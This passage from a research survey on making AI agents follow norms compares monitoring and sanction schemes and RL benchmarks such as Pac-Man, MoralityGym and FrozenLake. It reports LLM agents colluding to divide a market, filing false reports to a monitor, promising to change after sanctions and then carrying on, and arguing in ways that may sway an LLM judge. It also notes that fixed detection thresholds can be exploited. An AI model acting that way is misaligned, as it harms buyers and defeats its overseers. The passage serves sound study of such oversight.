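A removal counts as wrongful if GPT-5 mini never found the agent violating a norm during the run. At the same rate of correct removals, Ye and Steinhardt's best system made half as many wrongful removals as the one that removed every reported agent. They also give each system a single score for this trade-off, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. With fine-tuned agents, the scores were:

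| System | Marketing | Chatbot | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Check, and remove false reporters | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability score, equal penalties | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability score, rising penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

With the aggressively prompted agents included, the score with rising penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and non-compliant agent. Removing false reporters worked best against agents whose prompts encouraged misuse, because their reports exposed them. But this method did worse than chance in the chatbot competition with fine-tuned agents. Rising penalties are therefore safer for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents to expect.

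Small differences in the table mean little. Rising penalties scored 2.76 in the marketing environment in the main test, which used eight seeds, but 3.40 in a separate test with four. The definition of a wrongful removal may also exaggerate the faults of the fastest system, because removing an agent in round 2 counts as wrongful even if the agent would have violated a norm in round 5.

### Two firms that divide a market

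Plain-language norms may also fail because breaking them is profitable. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues tested this in *Institutional AI* (2026) using a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each sell products A and B. A is cheaper for firm 1 to make, and B is cheaper for firm 2.

Suppose each firm makes one product for $40 a unit and the other for $50, and the price of each product is $100 minus the number of units sold. If the firms compete, each sells about 23 units of its cheaper product and 13 of the other, and earns $722 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, it sells 30 units at $70 and earns $900. Buyers then get fewer units and pay $70 instead of $63. The firms can reach this outcome without exchanging messages, because each can see what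 the other produced in earlier rounds.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- *No governance.* The prompt tells each agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit.
- *A written constitution.* The prompt also prohibits collusion, dividing the market and restricting output. It warns that a regulator may be watching, but violations have no consequences.
- *A governance graph.* A public file lists the possible legal states of a firm, the moves between them and the sanction attached to each. A program enforces it.

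### The governance graph

The graph works much like the automata for temporal norms. A firm starts as "active", can move to "warning", "fined" and "suspended", and can also work its way back. Each rule specifies who it applies to, the type of norm, the action concerned, the condition that triggers enforcement and the consequence. For example, one rule places an obligation on any firm to choose its quantities independently, and evidence of collusion moves the firm from "active" to "warning".

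A program, not a language model, judges the firms. It checks the public figures for four signs: firms changing output together, firms' quantities staying close together, one firm dominating a product, and a firm specialising in one product. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm produces nothing for a fixed period. Before each round, both agents read a notice giving each firm's status and advice on how to regain good standing.

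As with the fine for theft in the orchard, the expected sanction has to outweigh the gain:

p · S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability that a firm's collusion leads to a sanction, S is the expected cost of the sanction and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is $178 and the lowest fine is 35% of $900, or $315. It deters the firm if p is at least 57%. At the 75% rate, p only has to be 26%.

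### Results with and without sanctions

Each condition had 90 runs across six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how far the firms specialised and dominated products compared with normal competition.

| | No governance | Constitution | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
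| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The constitution had little effect overall, and results varied by model. Collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two GPT-5 Mini agents. The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings.

The agents did not always obey the published rules. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine of the 90 runs had no enforcement. The sanctions probably explain much of the improvement, but the comparison can't isolate their effect because the graph also gave agents a new notice each round advising them to sell both products, and the constitution did not. A condition with the notices but no fines would show how much each contributed.

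The rating also misses some kinds of collusion. In the example, if each firm sold 15 units of each product, the price would again be $70 and each firm would earn $750, more than under competition. The rating would be 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The program might still detect that their quantities stayed close together, but a successful scheme of this kind would count as an improvement in the results. Profits fell under the graph, which suggests that the firms lost some of the gains from collusion, although part of the fall came from the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

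Sanctions may work less well when agents have to impose them on each other. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) gave language-model agents the option of paying to punish others in a game where players contribute to a shared fund. The same option makes people contribute more, but it brought no gain among the agents. Another approach is to prevent violations. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) cites a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade worked better than costly sanctions.

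### Who decides what matters to the agents?

Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, object that such simulations reveal little about the norms that language models would develop by themselves. They use "norm" for a pattern of behaviour instead of a written rule, and propose three tests for one:

- Agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
- The pattern depends, or once depended, on agents being able to reward or punish one another.
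- Other groups in similar conditions can settle on a different pattern.

The second test requires agents to have a stake, something they act as if they care about. In most experiments, the researchers supply it in the prompt. In one study, 24 agents met in pairs and each chose one of ten names. Both agents in a pair gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they differed. The group came to share a name, which passes all three tests, but older models of such games already predict this from the payoffs. The study shows that language models can sustain a norm when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show what reasons they would have without the points.

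In real use, the stakes are often vaguer. A purchasing agent may have instructions to "get a good deal" while its training also inclines it to help the supplier's agent, and neither aim has a score.

The objection applies strongly to the Cournot study. Its agents are prompted to maximise profit and its fines reduce profit, so the results mainly show that the models respond to the incentives described to them. The objection applies less to Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned agents. The compliant and non-compliant agents had the same goals, rewards and norms in their prompts but used the reporting system differently, so the difference must have come from their training. Researchers chose that training too, but it included nothing about reports or rivals.

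Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing open-ended instructions with explicit payoffs, and models before and after fine-tuning, to find out where an agent's stakes come from. They also warn that an agent may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. Experiments should therefore measure what agents do, as the Cournot study did by measuring quantities. Supplying the stakes is reasonable for a designer who only wants to know how agents with known goals behave under a norm base. It becomes a problem when someone uses the results to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals are unclear.

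### Sentences compared with formulas

The main advantage of stating a norm in a sentence is that it covers cases nobody has listed. A marketing norm against deception, for example, applies to both invented product claims and fake endorsements. The formal methods in earlier sections would require a label for each, and someone would have to write a program to recognise it in a post. Chowdhury and colleagues cite the work of encoding norms by hand as a reason to use language models.

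But a judge of this kind can miss when a duty began. Suppose GPT-5 mini judged the cleaning norm in the orchard from agent 1's last three steps. When the 20 steps ran out, that record would show a dirty river and an agent picking apples, but not the start of the duty. The three-state automaton for the same norm stores the fact that a duty is pending, however long ago it started. A longer record would help the judge, but every verdict would take more compute.

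Conflicts between plain-language norms are also harder to find in advance. The chatbot norms require agents to be helpful and forbid them to assist with illegal acts, but don't rank the two. A person can guess which should prevail when a user asks for help with a fraud. When a request is only slightly suspicious, the agent and the judge may guess differently, and the agent can't find this out beforehand. With formal norms, a designer could look for the overlap and set a priority before the simulation starts.

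Agents can also argue about norms written in plain language. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that agents handling purchases for an organisation openly justified their violations instead of hiding them. This openness makes violations easier for a monitor to find, but the agent's reasoning may persuade a judge that reads it.

A designer can combine the two approaches. The governance graph uses formulas to test for violations and sentences to explain the results to agents. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) translates regulations into rules that a program can check against an agent's full record of actions. The translation can go wrong. In the Cournot study, the rule required firms to choose their quantities independently, but the program checked for signs such as specialisation. Two firms that each specialised for their own reasons could therefore pay fines without breaking the rule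 as written.

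## Environments for testing norm-following

To compare methods for making agents follow norms, researchers need environments in which norms are hard to follow and violations are easy to count. A good test has five features:

- *A task whose best score requires violations.* If a cleaner river brings agent 1 more apples than the cleaning costs, it will clean whether or not it follows norms.
- *Labels for everything the norms mention.* A program can check a ban on eating blue ghosts only if something identifies the blue ghost at every step.
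- *A norm base that isolates one difficulty.* If an agent fails on a mixture of deadlines, exceptions and conflicts, the designer can't tell which of them caused the failure.
- *A known best compromise.* When norms conflict, no agent can avoid every violation, so the designer needs to know the lowest possible number.
- *Separate measures of task success and violations.* An agent that never moves may break no prohibitions, and an agent that wins every game may break all of them.

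### Pac-Man and its norms

Researchers have tested norm-following agents in the arcade game Pac-Man since 2019. In their 2026 study, Neufeld and colleagues used a small maze, five squares by eighteen, with 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that wander at random. At each step, Pac-Man moves in one of four directions or stops. The scoring works as follows:

- Each step costs 1 point, and each food pellet earns 10.
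- Eating the last food pellet wins the game and earns 500.
- Running into a ghost loses the game and costs 500.
- A power pellet scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 each.

The highest possible score is 1,795: 550 for the food, 500 for winning and 800 for eating both ghosts after each power pellet, minus 55 for the steps taken. A Pac-Man that never eats a ghost can score at most 995, so a ban on eating ghosts lowers the highest possible score by 800 points.

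The study uses four norms:

- *Vegan.* Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- *Permission.* Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost, but not the orange one.
- *Hungry.* Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- *Penalty.* If Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must stop for one turn.

These norms form six norm bases. The last two columns of the table follow from the rules, and the scores are upper limits.

| Norm base | Norms | Difficulty | Fewest violations in a won game | Highest score with that number |
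|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Vegan | A plain prohibition | 0 | 995 |
| Vegetarian | Vegan, permission | An exception | 0 | 1,395 |
| Hungry | Hungry | A deadline | 0 | 1,795 |
| HungryVegan | Hungry, vegan | A conflict | 1 | 1,195 |
| HungryVegetarian | Hungry, vegan, permission | A conflict that the exception removes | 0 | 1,395 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | Hungry, vegan, penalty | A contrary-to-duty obligation | 1 | 1,194 |

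### The run with exactly one violation

The two norms in HungryVegan conflict, so Pac-Man violates at least one of them in every normal win. It has to eat all the food to win, which takes its score past 100 unless it wastes hundreds of steps. If it has eaten no ghost by then, it has violated the hungry norm, and if it has eaten one, it has violated the vegan norm.

Pac-Man can limit itself to one norm violation by eating a single ghost in time, as the hungry norm requires, or by eating none at all. Neufeld and colleagues give priority to the hungry norm, so in the ideal run Pac-Man eats one ghost early and no others.

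Eating a ghost adds 200 points, which usually takes the score past the deadline of 100 at the same step, so the action that complies with the norm could also count as a violation. As with the cleaning norm, the designer can prevent this by making the deadline label true one step later.

### Two learning methods with opposite results

Neufeld and colleagues combined normative restraining bolts, which subtract a penalty for each violation, with two methods for training neural networks. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every action. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly in small steps. For each result, the researchers trained 20 policies and ran each for 10,000 games.

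| Norm base | Method | Games with the hungry norm violated | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 65% | 3.71 (all ghosts) | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 73% | 3.64 (all ghosts) | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 88% | 963 |
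| Hungry | DQN | 12% | – | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 6% | – | 83% | 1,441 |
| HungryVegan | DQN | 41% | 0.093 | 18% | 44 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 4% | 1.032 | 82% | 909 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 17% | 0.206 | 89% | 1,223 |
| HungryVegetarian | PPO | 5% | 0.400 | 86% | 1,194 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | DQN | 12% | 0.860 | 77% | 856 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 3% | 1.099 | 90% | 1,030 |

Both methods learned the plain prohibition almost perfectly. The vegan agents even won more games than agents without norms, probably because an agent that chases ghosts is more likely to run into one that is no longer scared.

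In the Vegetarian base, PPO ate fewer orange ghosts than DQN, but it also ate far fewer blue ghosts, which the norms allowed it to eat. It ate 0.73 blue ghosts per game, compared with 1.90 for DQN and 1.82 for PPO without norms. Neufeld and colleagues suspect that PPO had trouble telling the ghosts apart. Counting only violations would have made PPO look like the better learner, so a test of permissions should also count how often agents use them.

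The results for HungryVegan were nearly the opposite. PPO came close to the ideal run, eating about one ghost per game and missing the deadline in only 4% of games. DQN rarely ate a ghost, missed the deadline in 41% of games and won only 18%.

DQN's two violation figures add up to just under 0.5 per game, so at least half of its games had no violation. A normal win involves at least one, and a game can have none only if Pac-Man's score never reaches 100, either because a ghost catches it first or because it stalls. Like the merchant that circled near its home, Pac-Man can avoid violating either norm by giving up on its task. DQN would look better than PPO here if only violations were counted, and its failure is visible only in the wins and scores.

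The comparison also favours PPO. For each norm base, the researchers searched for suitable penalties with whichever method had done better in early trials, then reused those penalties for the other method. For HungryVegan, they searched with PPO and reused the penalties for DQN. However, DQN had also done much worse in the early trials, when both methods used hand-set penalties.

Adding the contrary-to-duty norm didn't make the problem harder. Agents using either method stopped for a turn after eating nearly every ghost, and DQN did much better than in HungryVegan. DQN's failure in HungryVegan therefore doesn't show that it can't learn a compromise between the two norms.

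In HungryVegetarian, Neufeld and colleagues also tried DQN with a second set of penalties. It missed the deadline in 8% of games instead of 17%, and the number of orange ghosts fell from 0.21 to 0.05 per game, but it scored about 41 fewer points. The second set is better by the study's weighted score with b = 10, so the first search had not found the best penalties. Chance is one likely reason, because the search used only five trained policies to evaluate each set.

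### Learning from images

Those agents received 83 numbers describing the game, such as the positions of the ghosts. In another test, DQN instead received two consecutive pictures of the screen. It still received the states of the automata that track the norms. The game supplied the labels, so the network didn't have to recognise violations in the pictures.

The image-based agents averaged only 0.0009 violations per game under the plain prohibition. Under the Vegetarian norm base, they ate about twice as many orange ghosts as the agents that received numbers instead of images. Scared ghosts turn pale orange or pale blue, and the program also converted the images to greyscale, which must have made the colours even harder to distinguish.

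With the hungry norm alone, the agents on average missed the deadline in 14% of games and won only 65%. The best of them missed it in 7% of games and won 86%, so results varied widely between training runs.

Training on images failed to produce good policies for the other three norm bases. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the delay between a mistake and its penalty. Pac-Man receives the vegan penalty as soon as it eats a ghost, but it receives the hungry penalty only when its score reaches 100, long after it could have eaten one. The network therefore learns to avoid ghosts well before it can connect the hungry penalty with avoiding them.

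### Comparison with earlier methods

Neufeld and colleagues compared their own results with the published figures for two earlier methods, Adam and Eiter's emergency plans (called "policy fixes" in the table) and OFTEN-DEEPRL:

| Method | Vegan: violations per game | Vegan: score | Vegetarian: violations per game | Vegetarian: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt with PPO | 0.005 | 839 | 0.024 | 963 |
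| Bolt with DQN | 0.009 | 869 | 0.053 | 1,214 |
| OFTEN-DEEPRL | 0.06 | 825 | 0.03 | 1,139 |
| Policy fixes | 0.19 | 793 | 0.05 | 900 |

The bolts clearly did best in the Vegan base. Results were closer in the Vegetarian base, where neither bolt beat OFTEN-DEEPRL on both violations and score. OFTEN-DEEPRL had fewer violations than the bolt with DQN and a higher score than the bolt with PPO.

The bolts also trained on more games, but both earlier methods need a model of the game, and their planning slows each training step. The comparison covers only the two simplest norm bases because they were the only ones the earlier researchers had modelled.

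Older studies used a larger maze. An agent that Noothigattu and colleagues trained in 2019, partly from demonstrations, averaged 0.03 violations of the vegan norm. The 2022 study of the normative supervisor reported averages of 0.02 and 0.04. The bolts had fewer violations even though ghosts are harder to avoid in the smaller maze, which suggests a real improvement. But because the mazes differ, it is impossible to say how large the improvement is, and scores are not comparable at all.

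Counting violations also means weighting them all equally, even if some are worse than others. Hatschka and colleagues found that their own filter performed similarly to the supervisor but produced ethically preferable results.

### MoralityGym

Pac-Man's norms are arbitrary, so they are easy to vary, but they don't test how an agent handles serious harm. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents 98 dilemmas based on the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by sacrificing fewer.

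The agent moves on a grid towards a goal. It can pull levers that redirect the trolleys, and it can push people, animals or robots. It gets 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 for each step and 100 if it is harmed. Harming others, or allowing them to be harmed, doesn't affect this reward, so an agent that maximizes only this reward has no reason to take a few extra steps to pull a lever.

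Each norm has a force, which determines its rank, and either requires or prohibits some pattern of behaviour. Rosen and colleagues call an ordered list of norms a Morality Chain. For each norm Nᵢ, a policy receives a value Mᵢ from 0 to 1, where 1 means full compliance. The overall score is

(w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + w_kM_k) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k),

where N₁ is the highest-ranked norm. The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1. The weight of each higher norm is the sum of all the weights below it, plus 1, divided by β, the smallest difference in compliance that the designer considers important. With β = 0.01 and two norms, the weights are 200 and 1.

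One dilemma shows how the ranking affects the score. A trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever to send the trolley towards two other people, or push a bystander into its path, killing one. One norm prohibits causing harm by pushing, and the other prohibits harm in proportion to the number of deaths. The weights give these scores:

| Action | Deaths | Score if the ban on pushing ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
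|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 2 | 0.998 | 0.602 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

The best compromise is known in both cases. If the ban on pushing ranks first, the agent should pull the lever, and if minimising deaths ranks first, it should push the bystander. But the scores are hard to interpret on their own. An agent that lets five people die unnecessarily scores 0.995 in one column, while the best possible score in the other is only 0.796. With more norms, the lower-ranked ones add almost nothing to the total. The longest chain in the tests has seven norms, and with β = 0.01 the highest-ranked norm would have a weight of about 2 trillion if all seven applied.

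The weights also don't rank risks strictly. Even when the ban on pushing ranks first, an agent can raise its score by accepting a chance of just under 0.5% that it pushes someone, if this reduces the deaths from five to none. The designer sets the acceptable risk by choosing β, as with the softened ranking for the self-driving car.

### Results in MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues compared a random agent with four learning agents. One used PPO to maximise only the task reward. Another, the shaped agent, used PPO with the moral cost subtracted from that reward. The other two, Lagrangian PPO and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), maximise reward while trying to keep the moral cost below a fixed limit. These are some of the average scores, calculated from the norms relevant to each dilemma:

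| Dilemma | Random | Reward only | Lagrangian PPO | CPO | Shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard lever | 0.265 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Seven-way lever problem | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Standard push | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Lever or self-sacrifice | 0.275 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Push, lever or self-sacrifice | 0.956 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

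The shaped agent had the highest score in all 14 reported combinations of dilemma and chain. The agent that maximised only reward scored lower than the random agent in 12 of them. In the last row of the table, the random agent scored 0.956, probably because it rarely pushes anyone and the chain puts the ban on pushing people first. CPO scored 0.849 in that row, which might look like a success without the random agent for comparison.

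A fixed limit on moral cost may not suit dilemmas. Every available action can have some cost, so a low limit is impossible to meet, and a high one allows both the least bad action and slightly worse ones. The shaped agent has a reason to keep reducing the cost. It also had an advantage because its penalties used the same ranking of norms as the final score.

In the results for individual norms, CPO and the shaped agent protected people and animals almost perfectly but often came to harm themselves. The reward-only agent usually protected itself, which its reward encouraged. The software also measures average task reward, but the main comparison reports only the moral scores, so it doesn't show how often the best agents reached the goal.

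The moral cost used in training is also flawed because, for norms about particular acts such as pushing, it penalizes only the agent's first violation in a run. An agent that has pushed one person receives no further penalty under that norm for pushing another, although it is still penalized for the additional harm. Neufeld and colleagues reset their automata to avoid this problem.

Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict chain cannot represent a dilemma between two norms of equal rank. The chains also contain no permissions, so the benchmark doesn't test exceptions like those in the Vegetarian base.

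### Norms on a frozen lake

*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP-Planning on RL-Training for the FrozenLake and Extensions* (Schmitt, 2025) uses a version of FrozenLake in which, unlike in Pac-Man and MoralityGym, an agent's moves don't always go as intended. The agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Each move has an 80% chance of going in the intended direction, a 10% chance of sliding to the left, and a 10% chance of sliding to the right.

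Schmitt added presents for the agent to collect and a figure called the traverser, which follows a fixed path unknown to the agent. Cracked tiles break if both stand on them at once. The ten norms include two pairs in which one norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation:

- The agent must not enter the traverser's tile. If it does, it must keep moving in the same direction.
- The agent must not leave the safe tiles, which have no holes beside them. If it does, it must return to one.

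The norms apply to the move that actually happens, so an agent that slides onto the traverser's tile commits a violation even if it tried to avoid the tile. A test would have to record both the chosen move and the actual one to distinguish chosen violations from accidental ones.

The agents combined Q-learning with a planner that ranked the norms. For each setting, Schmitt evaluated 100 trained policies in 100 runs each. On one small level, adding the two norms about safe tiles raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 61% to 85%, because staying away from holes also helps the agent reach the goal. So this level doesn't show whether an agent would follow the norms when they interfere with its task.

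A larger level with three presents is a better test, because the agent has to take risks to collect them all:

| Norms in the planner, besides reaching the goal | Runs that reached the goal | Presents missed per run | Moves from safe to unsafe tiles per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 0.64 | 4.93 |
| Safe tiles | 80% | 2.03 | 1.89 |
| Safe tiles and presents, with presents ranked below returning to safety | 83% | 2.02 | 1.73 |
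| Safe tiles and presents, with both ranked equally | 60% | 1.44 | 3.51 |

Raising the rank of the presents by one level changed the path the agent learned. The agent collected more presents but reached the goal less often.

Norms about the traverser worked less well. In one level, adding them reduced the share of successful runs from 32% to 13%, but the agent still entered the traverser's tile as often as before, about 0.11 times per run. The planner treated the traverser as stationary, so the agent turned back whenever the traverser blocked its way. In another level, when Schmitt removed the duty to reach the goal and used the planner at every step, agents tended to circle on safe tiles and only 31% of runs succeeded.

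Schmitt also tested ways of enforcing norms on trained agents, including one that allowed only the actions with the fewest violations at the next step. On one level, this method enforced the contrary-to-duty norms and the duty to reach the goal, but not the bans that the contrary-to-duty norms depend on. Failures to return to a safe tile fell from 1.70 to 0.70 per run, but departures from safe tiles rose from 2.52 to 5.51, and the share of successful runs fell from 51% to 11%. An agent can repeatedly break the ban on leaving safe tiles and still satisfy the contrary-to-duty norm by returning each time, so counting only violations of the contrary-to-duty norm would have missed the rise in departures.

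Subtracting penalties from the reward worked better. In one test on the largest grid, it raised the share of successful runs from 56% to 74% and reduced encounters with the traverser from 0.40 to 0.22 per run. This method learns from what the traverser does rather than relying on the planner's mistaken assumption about it.

### Nine gridworlds

In *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, Pihlakas (2025) built nine gridworlds to test whether agents can balance several aims. Pihlakas doesn't state these aims as norms, but some have the same structure. For example, an agent that must keep its food level between two limits has something like a maintenance obligation.

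For most of the tests, Pihlakas changed the layout between training and testing. The comparison included three standard learning methods in several versions, the language model GPT-4o-mini and a set of handwritten rules. The scores below are for changing layouts, and higher is better:

| Environment | Random | Best trained agent | GPT-4o-mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect food | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
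| Collect food and avoid dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.81 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Collect food and avoid moving predators | −3.81 | 19.16 | −67.25 | 18.19 |
| Keep food within limits | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Eat slowly enough for food to regrow | 9.04 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |
| Keep food and drink within limits | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| The same, while collecting gold | −177.25 | −174.82 | −169.05 | 16.73 |
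| The same, while collecting gold and silver | −176.47 | −173.47 | −167.60 | 16.82 |
| Share one source of food with another agent | −87.45 | −81.79 | 11.35 | 41.50 |

The trained agents could collect food and avoid danger, but they did little better than random when too much food was as bad as too little, a problem that simple rules solved. GPT-4o-mini shared food much better than the trained agents but did far worse than random with moving predators. However, it is a small model from 2024, and Pihlakas tested it for only one episode per environment, so these results don't show how current models would perform.

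The handwritten rules are meant to give roughly the best possible score. In the environment where food regrows, the agent following them scored lower than the random agent because it went straight to the food and had no rule for letting it regrow. The random agent took a while to find any, which gave the food time to spread. Without a reliable best score, a designer can't tell how much an agent could improve.

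Trained agents did much worse in the sharing test when the layouts changed. The best DQN agent scored −5.50 and the best PPO agent −3.64 when training and testing used the same layout, but the best trained agent scored −81.79 when the layouts changed. Agents that seem to have learned to share may therefore have learned only what to do on one map. The Pac-Man agents trained and played in the same maze, so their results don't show whether they could follow the same norms in a new one.

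The published tables combine all the aims in each environment into a single score, although the software records them separately. The tables also report averages, which can hide rare failures. Pihlakas saw cases in which DQN did well in 95% of training runs and failed badly in the other 5%.

### Missing difficulties

The Pac-Man norm bases have at most three norms each, and every conflict is between just two norms. A self-driving car would have to follow many more norms. Neufeld and colleagues expect their search for penalties to need only modestly more trials for larger norm bases, but they have not tested this. The best compromise would also be harder to identify. A reader can work it out from the rules in HungryVegan, but with 20 interacting norms a designer might have to solve the whole planning problem to find it.

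The tests also rely on perfect labels. The simulator provides the exact facts, such as which ghost Pac-Man ate or which tile the agent is on, but a robot would have to infer them from its sensors. A detector that wrongly reported an eaten ghost at one step in every thousand would produce an average of 0.2 false violations in a 200-step game, more than 20 times the real rate for the vegan DQN agent. Neufeld and colleagues warn that such errors could slow learning and produce worse policies, because the agent would be penalized for some violations it didn't commit and not for some that it did. A designer could measure this effect by adding errors to the labels during training and counting violations with the correct labels.

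Nearly all these tests have only one learning agent, which is their most important limitation for studying agents with conflicting goals. Pac-Man's ghosts wander at random, and the traverser follows a fixed path. Only the food-sharing test has two agents that learn at the same time. Melting Pot and the marketing, chatbot and fishery simulations have several agents that respond to one another, but the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do, so the best compromise is harder to define.

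The same would happen in Pac-Man if the ghosts could learn. A ghost that tried to win would flee whenever it was scared, and Pac-Man might be unable to catch one before reaching a score of 100. The hungry norm could then be impossible to fulfil, even when it is the only norm in the norm base. To judge Pac-Man fairly, a designer would have to run it against ghosts of known skill and find the fewest violations possible against each.
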